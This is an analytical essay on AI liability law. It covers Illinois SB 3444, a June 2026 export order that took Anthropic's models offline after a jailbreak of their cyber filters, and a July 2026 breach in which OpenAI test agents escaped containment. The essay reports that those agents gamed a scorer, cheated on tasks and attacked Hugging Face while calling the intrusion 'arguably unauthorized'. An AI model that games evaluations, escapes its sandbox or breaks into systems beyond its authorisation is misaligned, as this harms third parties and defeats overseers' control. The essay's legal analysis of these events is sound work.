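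A developer that already had a similar protocol could qualify by agreeing to follow the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, the basis for the Code of Practice that OpenAI and others had already signed. The bill requires an agreement to be bound but does not mention compliance. The European Commission could fine a company that signed the Code and then broke it, but victims in Chicago might still be unable to sue.

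An agreement with a federal agency would also be enough if it gave the agency access to the developer's models, helped the agency evaluate them for dangers such as cyberattacks, and let the government release information about models already on the market. The agency would not have to conclude that any model was safe. The developer would certify the agreement to the state's Attorney General. A false certification would violate the Act, but the bill sets no penalty for it.

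Read literally, the bill might protect even reckless developers who use the European or federal route, because it treats them as meeting every condition for protection. A court would probably reject that reading. Compliance with another state's "substantially similar" safety framework would also qualify. Developers might therefore have gained protection from lawsuits in Illinois by complying with California's SB 53, which provides no such protection itself.

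SB 3444 has no expiry date, but it would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers. The federal rules would not need to include a liability shield. The disclosure duties in the FRONTIER Act, for example, would probably have ended the protection in Illinois. The bill has no provision for lawsuits over harm that occurred before the bill stopped applying.

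### A careless developer and 150 deaths

Suppose an extremist group uses a model to make a nerve agent and releases it in a Chicago railway station, killing 150 people. The developer had published both documents and followed its protocol before releasing the model. A month before the attack, a software update accidentally switched off the filter that blocks questions about chemical weapons. The company did not check its filters after the update, as its competitors routinely do, so nobody there knew about the fault. The company was careless but not reckless. If an engineer had reported the fault and a manager had decided to leave the filter off, a court could well call that reckless.

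Under SB 3444, the families could recover nothing from the careless developer. They could sue the attackers, who would probably have little money. The bill protects only frontier developers, so the families could also sue the company that built the app the attackers used, if that company was careless and had never trained a frontier model.

Without the bill, the families could sue the developer for negligence, or argue that the broken filter made its product defective. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) says Illinois product liability law heavily favours consumers. The families might still lose over causation or whether the developer had a duty to protect strangers. If they won $5 million for each death, the developer would owe $750 million.

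| | Recovery from the developer under SB 3444 | Recovery without SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| **150 deaths, careless developer** | None | Possible, with proof of carelessness or a defect, and of causation |
| **150 deaths, reckless developer** | Possible, with proof of recklessness | Possible |
| **99 deaths, no other serious injuries, less than $1 billion in property damage, careless developer** | Possible, under ordinary law | Possible |

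At $5 million per death, a careless developer could owe $495 million for 99 deaths and nothing for 100. Near the threshold, the developer's lawyers would have a reason to argue that more people were seriously injured, and the victims' lawyers would have to argue that fewer were.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the critics

OpenAI's public case for the bill was fairly general. A spokesperson quoted by Munis (2026) in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. The company also wanted consistent state rules that could inform a national framework. It told CBS News that these rules should include penalties for noncompliance like those in California and New York, but SB 3444 contained no such penalties.

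OpenAI had asked for something similar in California in August 2025, when its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, sent Governor Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critical essay by nomadsvagabonds, describes the letter as a request for a "safe harbor" from California's regulations and calls it "regulatory arbitrage", an attempt to choose the easiest set of rules. The letter concerned the rules a company must follow, while SB 3444 would have used a similar shortcut to block lawsuits by victims.

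Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who leads its work with state and local governments, called it "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This was an exaggeration, because the bill left developers liable for recklessness and for smaller disasters. Anthropic offered to work with Cunningham on changes and supported a different bill, SB 3261, which would have required safety and child protection plans, independent audits and reports of serious incidents. According to Munis, SB 3261 would also have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

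Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called SB 3444 a contender for the "worst state AI bill of all time", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities does not typically depend on whether the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly, and that proving intent in an AI case would be very hard. Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible", saying it offered near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for a very weak requirement.

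### Whether disclosure should earn protection

There is a sensible case for uniform disclosure rules, because a developer that can send the same safety protocol to Brussels, Sacramento and Springfield spends less on lawyers without making anyone less safe. But regulators can accept a shared document without taking away anyone's right to sue. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reported that OpenAI made the same argument for a national standard when it supported SB 315, Illinois's audit law. SB 315 contains no liability shield. SB 3444 would not have made liability uniform. If the nerve agent had also killed people in Indiana, an Indiana court could have applied Indiana law to their deaths.

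Offering companies protection from liability in exchange for disclosure is more promising, because a company that fears lawsuits less might look harder for dangers and be more open about what it finds.

However, SB 3444 would have given developers little incentive to test their models rigorously for dangerous capabilities. Recklessness depends largely on what a company knows. A developer might lose its protection if it ran a demanding test, learned that its model could help make a nerve agent and released it with weak safeguards, but a developer that ran an easy test and found nothing would probably keep its protection. In an ordinary negligence case, victims could argue that the second developer should have run a better test. The bill would have removed that argument, while still allowing victims to use the first developer's test results as evidence against it.

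Publishing a report also does not show that a company took reasonable care. Suppose a developer commits in its protocol to asking a model 50 questions about chemical weapons, while its competitors spend months testing their models with chemists. If the developer asks the 50 questions, reports the results accurately and releases the model, it has met the bill's testing conditions, and a court could not remove its protection just because the test was inadequate. Under SB 1047, a weak protocol would have counted against the developer.

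Supporters could reply that juries judge precautions with hindsight, and that a single mistake could bankrupt a company whose models do a great deal of good. These concerns are reasonable, but they support a cap on damages, or a defence for developers that meet a demanding standard set by someone else. When Congress limited the liability of nuclear operators and vaccine makers, it also arranged compensation for victims. SB 3444 created no compensation fund and did not require insurance.

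The shield would have weakened incentives most for disasters whose damages developers could afford to pay. In May 2026, Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to raise money at a valuation of $900 billion. The $750 million award in the example is less than 0.1 per cent of that, so a company of this size could probably pay it and, without the shield, would have a financial reason to check its filters. No developer could pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe, so the shield would have made less difference to incentives in that case.

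### The federal RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had proposed a narrower exchange in the U.S. Senate, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act. It would protect an AI developer from civil liability for errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its product to serve a client. In a press release (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025), she denied that this was "blanket immunity" and said professionals would remain responsible for their advice.

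To qualify for protection under the RISE Act, a developer would have to publish a specification of how its model should behave and a model card describing the model's training data, performance and limits. According to LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025*, the developer could redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. SB 3444 allowed broader redactions and required no justification. According to Particle.news' *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits*, the RISE Act would also require developers to update their documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant failure, and would not protect recklessness or fraud.

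If a doctor carelessly accepts a dangerous dose that an AI system suggests, the patient can still sue the doctor, who usually has malpractice insurance. The disclosures also go to someone trained to use them. The victims of the nerve-agent attack would have had no equivalent person to sue. Under the RISE Act, though, a patient might recover nothing from the doctor or the developer if the doctor takes every reasonable precaution and still misses a fault in the software. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* showed the bill still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026.

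### What happened to the Illinois bill

SB 3444 never left committee. The Senate extended the bill's deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the official record (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). BillTrack50 still listed it there in July, and the legislature does not appear to have revived it since.

OpenAI had changed its position about a week earlier. In written testimony to the Illinois Senate, which Transformer obtained, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI wrote that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said the company had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that it had been "silent" on the safe harbor, which some people took as an endorsement.

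This explanation is hard to accept, because SB 3444 did not require developers to publish anything. The protocol and the report were only conditions for protection from lawsuits, so without that protection the bill would have had almost no effect. Transformer also reported that the bill's sponsor had described it as "an initiative of OpenAI". An OpenAI spokesperson said that getting legislation right was an iterative process. The company may have been persuaded by the criticism, or it may have seen that the bill was unpopular and unlikely to pass.

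OpenAI and Anthropic then supported SB 315, which Transformer describes as a continuation of SB 3261. Cunningham himself led the package of bills that included it, according to CBS News' *Illinois Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*. The House passed SB 315 110 to 0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

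Legislators amended the new law to state that it creates no route for private citizens to sue, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. SB 3261's liability for injuries to children does not appear to have survived either. But victims keep whatever claims they already had. Legal Examiner notes that traditional negligence and product liability law may still apply, so the families in the nerve-agent example could sue the careless developer.

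## The June 2026 order that took Anthropic's models offline

No American statute explicitly gives the federal government the power to shut down a dangerous AI model. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what companies may send abroad, to order Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return for more than two weeks. No injury or loss caused by either model had come to light before the order.

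### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with filters meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had tried to break those filters before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

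Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round them. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised the matter with the White House, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei then had a series of tense calls with senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

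Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required the company, until further notice, to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restriction, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic disabled both models within hours and left its older models running.

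The worldwide shutdown was a side effect of the order, because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. Otherwise, Americans could have kept using Fable 5, including any American criminal who had learned Amazon's technique. Like SB 1047's shutdown duty, the order could not have stopped people from using downloaded copies, but Anthropic had not published the weights.

### The terms of the return

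Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing listed "trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious ways to bypass those safeguards, and staff and computing power for testing.

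Lutnick's 26 June letter refers to a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but does not elaborate (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Neither side appears to have published a fuller agreement. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), which another developer would struggle to turn into a test its own model could pass.

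### What Amazon had found

The order was based on anticipated misuse. Anthropic said nobody had shown it a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that had led to a harmful result, and the government has not publicly identified an attack that used either model. The government also did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a safety rule, so the order differed from the enforcement before harm that SB 1047 would have allowed. The dispute was over how much danger Amazon's discovery revealed.

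David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past the barrier between the consumer model and the unrestricted abilities of Mythos, and that the breach involved the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, reported by Tom's Hardware, officials asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and when he refused, the administration acted "reluctantly". A senior official told Politico, as relayed by IAPP, that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

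Anthropic's account was much milder. It said Amazon had essentially asked Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and that Fable had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Its first statement did not mention that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic disclosed in a later post. But Anthropic said every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models.

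If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable did almost nothing to stop attackers, because they could have used another model. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the result. Security experts made a similar argument in an open letter, writing that AI had been producing working exploits "at superhuman levels since last year". The letter is useful support but not entirely independent, since Anthropic had reportedly engaged Katie Moussouris, a security expert involved with it, to review Amazon's research (Fortune, 2026).

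Anthropic also argued that the government's standard, applied to everyone, would halt all new frontier models, because no company can make a model impossible to jailbreak. That is true if any jailbreak meets the standard, but not if the jailbreak must unlock abilities no other public model has, which is roughly what Sacks alleged. The government never published the evidence needed to tell whether Amazon's technique met this narrower test.

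Regulators can have good reason to act before the evidence is complete. A capable attacker needs only hours to use a working jailbreak, so a regulator that takes a month to study it may act too late. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, blamed Anthropic for dismissing the concerns. But a halt of a few days could have dealt with the emergency, and Lutnick's letter had no end date.

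### Export control as an off switch

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The letter cited two powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither power required the government to show that anybody had misused the models. The government had to find an unacceptable risk, but it gave Anthropic no estimate of that risk and no technical report.

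In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the finding some factual basis, but considers the order's reach unprecedented. The order turned a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence into a ban that also covered a security engineer at a British hospital.

Whether the law applies to an AI model depends on what counts as the export. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three possibilities in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

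| What counts as the export | Whom a control would affect | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **The model's weights** | Foreign employees who handle them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| **Dangerous answers, such as attack code** | Foreign users who get past the filters | The letter restricted whole models, not particular answers |
| **Any use of the running model** | Every foreign user | Commerce had long treated remote use of software as outside export control |

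The order depended on the third reading, which is the weakest. A person who asks Fable a question receives an answer but never sees the weights or source code. Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology, is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. This suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it, though legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt about what the law already covers.

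The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory might acquire much of what export controls are supposed to protect through distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the export rules already allow a similar risk. Giving a foreigner in the United States the compiled version of a program does not count as an export, even though a determined engineer could use it to reconstruct the controlled source code.

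### Notice and appeal

Anthropic had about a day of phone calls before the order and no formal hearing. It said officials described the problem only verbally. The letter explained how to apply for a licence, but a company can't write a very good application without knowing what it has to disprove.

Export regulations allow appeals to the Commerce under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, but that official would have had to overrule Lutnick, his own superior. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court, although a judge can probably still hear a claim that an agency exceeded its legal authority. Anthropic negotiated instead, and does not appear to have tried either route.

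Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued in a federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled. The firm dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge ruled on whether the order was lawful, and the government could issue another like it.

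Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress, including Jay Obernolte, also questioned the order, writing to Lutnick on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked which evaluations supported the order, whether other public models had the same abilities, what would persuade the department to lift it, and whether officials had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

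### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and design a voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the scheme, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

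The deadline was 1 August, so the scheme was not yet in effect when Anthropic released Fable. The 30-day review might have revealed the problem Amazon discovered before the public release, but earlier government testing of Anthropic's safeguards had not found it, or at least had not stopped the release.

The executive order also states that nothing in its section on testing authorises compulsory licensing of new models, but Lutnick's letter imposed a licence requirement. The two are legally compatible because Lutnick relied on export law and the executive order leaves agencies' other powers intact. Still, a developer that read "voluntary" in the executive order had little reason to expect the letter.

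OpenAI seemed to take the order as a warning. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step while officials worked out a repeatable process. OpenAI complied without an export order, but its compliance was only weakly voluntary, because officials had just forced a competitor's best models offline.

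### Power without a standard

Rozenshtein objects that officials can switch off a frontier model without a published standard for when they should, or a process for deciding who is right about the facts. He does not argue that the government was wrong to worry or that it plainly lacked legal authority. He thinks the export-control theory is plausible, at least compared with the Pentagon's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But if remote access isn't clearly an export, the blanket ban needs a preventive justification, namely that Anthropic's filters were too weak to keep dangerous answers from foreigners. The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the filters were too weak, and nobody independent was responsible for resolving the dispute.

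The gap also makes it hard to rule out worse motives. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as vindicating the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Amazon's report may have shown a unique danger, or officials may have been punishing a company they disliked. With a published test, outsiders could have compared Fable with its rivals and formed a view.

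The administration gave conflicting accounts of what would end the ban. Sacks said it could end once Anthropic patched the jailbreak. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences.

Supporters of the order can answer that a detailed standard takes months to write and reveals to attackers what the government knows. These concerns justify keeping some evidence secret, and perhaps a short emergency order, but they don't explain why the company itself received no written account of the problem, or why a review by cleared experts could not have followed within days.

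In an essay on 10 June, two days before the letter, Amodei had himself proposed a version of this power. He wanted the government to be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, said Amodei's "fear mongering" had brought the order on. But Amodei could consistently support a power with safeguards and object to its use without them. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write the standards and the process. The bills that followed the July breach of Hugging Face include proposals for both, and in Europe the Commission already has an explicit power to withdraw a model.

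### Who lost access

Anthropic said the order affected a model available to "hundreds of millions of people". That figure describes the model's potential audience better than the damage, since Fable had been out for only three days and older models such as Opus 4.8 still worked. Businesses whose software switched automatically to Anthropic's latest model were the most exposed. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that internal tools and customer services could stop working even at firms with only American staff. Legion said the cut-off threatened its survival. No public estimate of the total cost seems to exist.

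The loss of Mythos 5 may have mattered more, because its users were looking for weaknesses in important systems before attackers could find them. Axios reported that the withdrawal had stunted the cyber capabilities of allied countries. Nobody has documented an attack that succeeded because a defender lacked the model, so this harm is as hard to measure as the one the order was meant to prevent. Shutting off a model that both attackers and defenders use can increase the danger, and Lutnick's letter included no transition period for defenders.

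Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, responded to the order by writing that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". A week before the government cut off other users' access, Trump had tried to protect the American military from a similar loss. He had signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system on which American forces depend.

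## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the liability bills it prompted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, without a person approving each one. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Members of Congress responded with bills that would make it easier to hold developers liable for such attacks, and the sponsors of one bill want executives to face prison.

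### The escape and the damage

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so the results would show the models' full abilities. It ran the agents on isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the open internet. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a research model it never intended to release.

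Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident came from those 198. Agents that were stuck began leaving messages for others on an internal system meant for something else. They also reached the internet through that system and looked on Hugging Face for help with the test.

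Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026). Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Most agents had already found the correct answer by cheating, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the attack did not improve their scores.

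The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for internal systems. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported no evidence that the intruder had tampered with the public models and datasets that its users download. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the breach to the police. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what this cost.

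When Hugging Face announced the breach, it knew that an AI system had carried it out but didn't know whose system it was. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and connected it to the breach the next day. The outside researchers' agreement with OpenAI did not cover the extent of the damage or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, so most of the public information about both comes from the two companies.

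### Other agent incidents in 2026

LawAI (2026) reports that by late August, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also announced serious failures to contain agents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, adds that agents targeted an Australian government website containing health information, and that researchers have linked OpenAI's agents to a May attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages. OpenAI said it was investigating the RubyGems attack, and it has notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' behaviour.

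### A warning shot, or a system following instructions

The July breach showed that a model could hack another company without a person directing the attack. Mass harm was still hypothetical, since the breach killed nobody and shut down no hospital or power grid.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. One of the outside investigators, in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". On this reading, legislators should treat the breach as a precursor and act before a worse incident.

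Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, described the breach much more calmly in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. By most accounts, he said, the system "was directed to do something, and then did it", finding security flaws along the way. He accepted that the breach raised legitimate security concerns but criticised a proposed federal shutdown mandate, which might have done little about an attack that OpenAI discovered only after it was over.

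Thierer is right about the goal, since OpenAI had told the agents to exploit software, but it had told them to do so inside a test. One agent's written reasoning, which OpenAI published, described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". The behaviour had also started outside hacking tests. On 8 May an agent with a spreadsheet to complete tried to get round the block on internet access because the task depended on files it could not reach. That attempt failed, but by 26 May other agents had succeeded. Giving an agent a spreadsheet to complete does not seem to amount to directing it to attack its operator's network.

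The breach is weaker evidence about the later steps towards a catastrophe. The agents escaped, cooperated and broke into another company's systems, but they were trying to get test answers. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account of the breach told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An agent can still do serious damage without trying to. On 4 July the agents' volume of activity knocked out one of OpenAI's internal systems, and a similar outage at a hospital could hurt patients. The breach therefore makes a large accident more plausible, but does not provide a reliable basis for estimating how likely one is.

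### Why computer-crime law fits an agent badly

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. A victim that loses at least $5,000 can also sue. Hugging Face's repair costs probably exceeded that, and its attacker plainly had no authorisation, but the law is difficult to apply to the breach because it requires the access to be intentional.

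An agent is not a legal person, so nobody can prosecute or sue it. A company's intent normally comes from its employees, and no evidence has emerged that anybody at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers or knew that they were doing so. One part of the Act covers reckless damage, but only if the access was intentional. The Act also bars civil claims under it for negligently designed software.

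OpenAI could not avoid liability simply by blaming the agents. Dickinson Wright notes that the Restatement (Third) of Agency treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. This helps to attribute the agents' actions to OpenAI, but it doesn't show that OpenAI intended them. If a firm's delivery robot drives into a neighbour's garage, the firm is responsible for what the robot did, but it has not deliberately broken in.

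If a human contractor had written, as the agents did, that an intrusion was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, a prosecutor would have strong evidence of intent. Rhode Island's S 358 includes a presumption about an AI agent's mental state, but federal hacking law has no equivalent.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime statute and its unfair competition law, arguing that the company can't avoid the consequences by saying "an AI did it". California's statute generally requires a knowing act, so the plaintiff faces much the same problem. It may also have to explain why it, rather than a company whose computers the agents entered, is entitled to sue. OpenAI is contesting the case, pointing to its technical report, its decision to slow development and a model it held back for safety reasons.

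Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is suing OpenAI and Sam Altman personally under consumer protection law, which avoids the question of intent. He wants the court to stop the company from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. If the court agreed, it would impose a mandatory safety control that no legislature has passed.

### What a negligence claim would need

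Hugging Face does not appear to have sued OpenAI, and the two companies worked together on the investigation. If Hugging Face sued for negligence, it would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a loss the law compensates. It would not have to prove that anyone intended the attack.

OpenAI's own report would be the best evidence of carelessness. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

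| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| **Late May** | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board |
| **27 June** | A monitoring tool detected agents probing the internal network | Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that it need not stop |
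| **5 July** | Staff found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal system | OpenAI took the system offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July |

OpenAI's decision to resume testing is probably its hardest to defend, because agents reached the internet again the next day. The company would answer that it had fixed the flaws it knew about and that the agents then found one that nobody had discovered. That may not be enough, because negligence generally depends on whether a company could foresee the kind of harm that occurred, not the exact route to it. By 5 July, OpenAI had good evidence that its systems did not reliably contain these agents.

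OpenAI also says that the guardrails it uses in its public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. It had a sensible reason to remove safeguards that make a model refuse, since the test was meant to measure what the model could do. But a monitor that only alerted staff would have had little effect on those measurements, so a plaintiff would ask why OpenAI wasn't running one. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response, but a court would have to judge the company on what its staff knew or should have known at the time.

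The type of loss would be a bigger obstacle for Hugging Face. American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. The cost of staff overtime and forensic consultants looks like a purely financial loss, though judges could disagree about whether a compromised server counts as damaged property. OpenAI could also argue that Hugging Face shared the blame, because the agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems and used credentials that its users had left exposed online.

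The lawsuit would also depend heavily on OpenAI's willingness to come forward. Hugging Face could not identify the attacker by itself, and a company that expects to be sued has a reason to publish less than OpenAI did. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI called voluntary reports insufficient and asked for mandatory incident reporting, with power to investigate serious cases. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that companies and the government should publish more about incidents and about how well safeguards work. Mandatory reporting would help victims even if Congress never changed the rules on fault, because they need to know which company to sue.

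### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senator Josh Hawley, who had co-sponsored the AI LEAD Act a year earlier, chaired that hearing. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that his call for new AI regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. On 1 October he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act.

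The bill has separate rules for operators, who run an agent, and developers, who build it. According to MeriTalk, an operator would be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offences.

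Suppose a travel agency tells an AI agent to find cheap hotel rooms, and the agent breaks into a hotel chain's booking system. The agency knowingly ran the agent, but if it had no warning of this behaviour, it was hardly reckless. If the agent had done the same thing the week before and the agency left it running, the agency was probably reckless. The developer's liability would depend on its safeguards. If the developer had skipped monitoring that its competitors use, the hotel chain would have a good case against it. If the developer had taken every reasonable precaution and the agent still got round them, it would owe nothing under the bill.

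Because of that last result, the bill does not impose strict liability. The standard for operators is recklessness combined with knowing use of the agent. The standard for developers is close to negligence, because "had reason to know" and "reasonable safeguards" both compare a company's conduct with that of a sensible company. News coverage can give a different impression. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, wrote that Hawley was pushing for "strict developer liability", and Hawley summarised the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it".

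Hawley's descriptions also differ from the announced bill. In a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wrote that companies would be liable when they designed agents "in a reckless fashion", which would be harder to prove than a failure to use reasonable safeguards. It is also unclear whose recklessness would make an operator liable. Hawley wrote about users who deploy agents recklessly, but MeriTalk's account of the bill applies the word to the damage the agent causes. If courts had to decide whether the agent was reckless, they would again face the problem of attributing a mental state to a machine.

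The condition about knowledge would rarely protect a frontier developer. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to find out how well its models could hack. A developer that avoided such tests would gain little, since it would still have "reason to know" what comparable models can do. The bill would therefore give companies less incentive to stay ignorant than Illinois's SB 3444 would have. Most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, and courts have almost no experience judging safeguards for AI agents.

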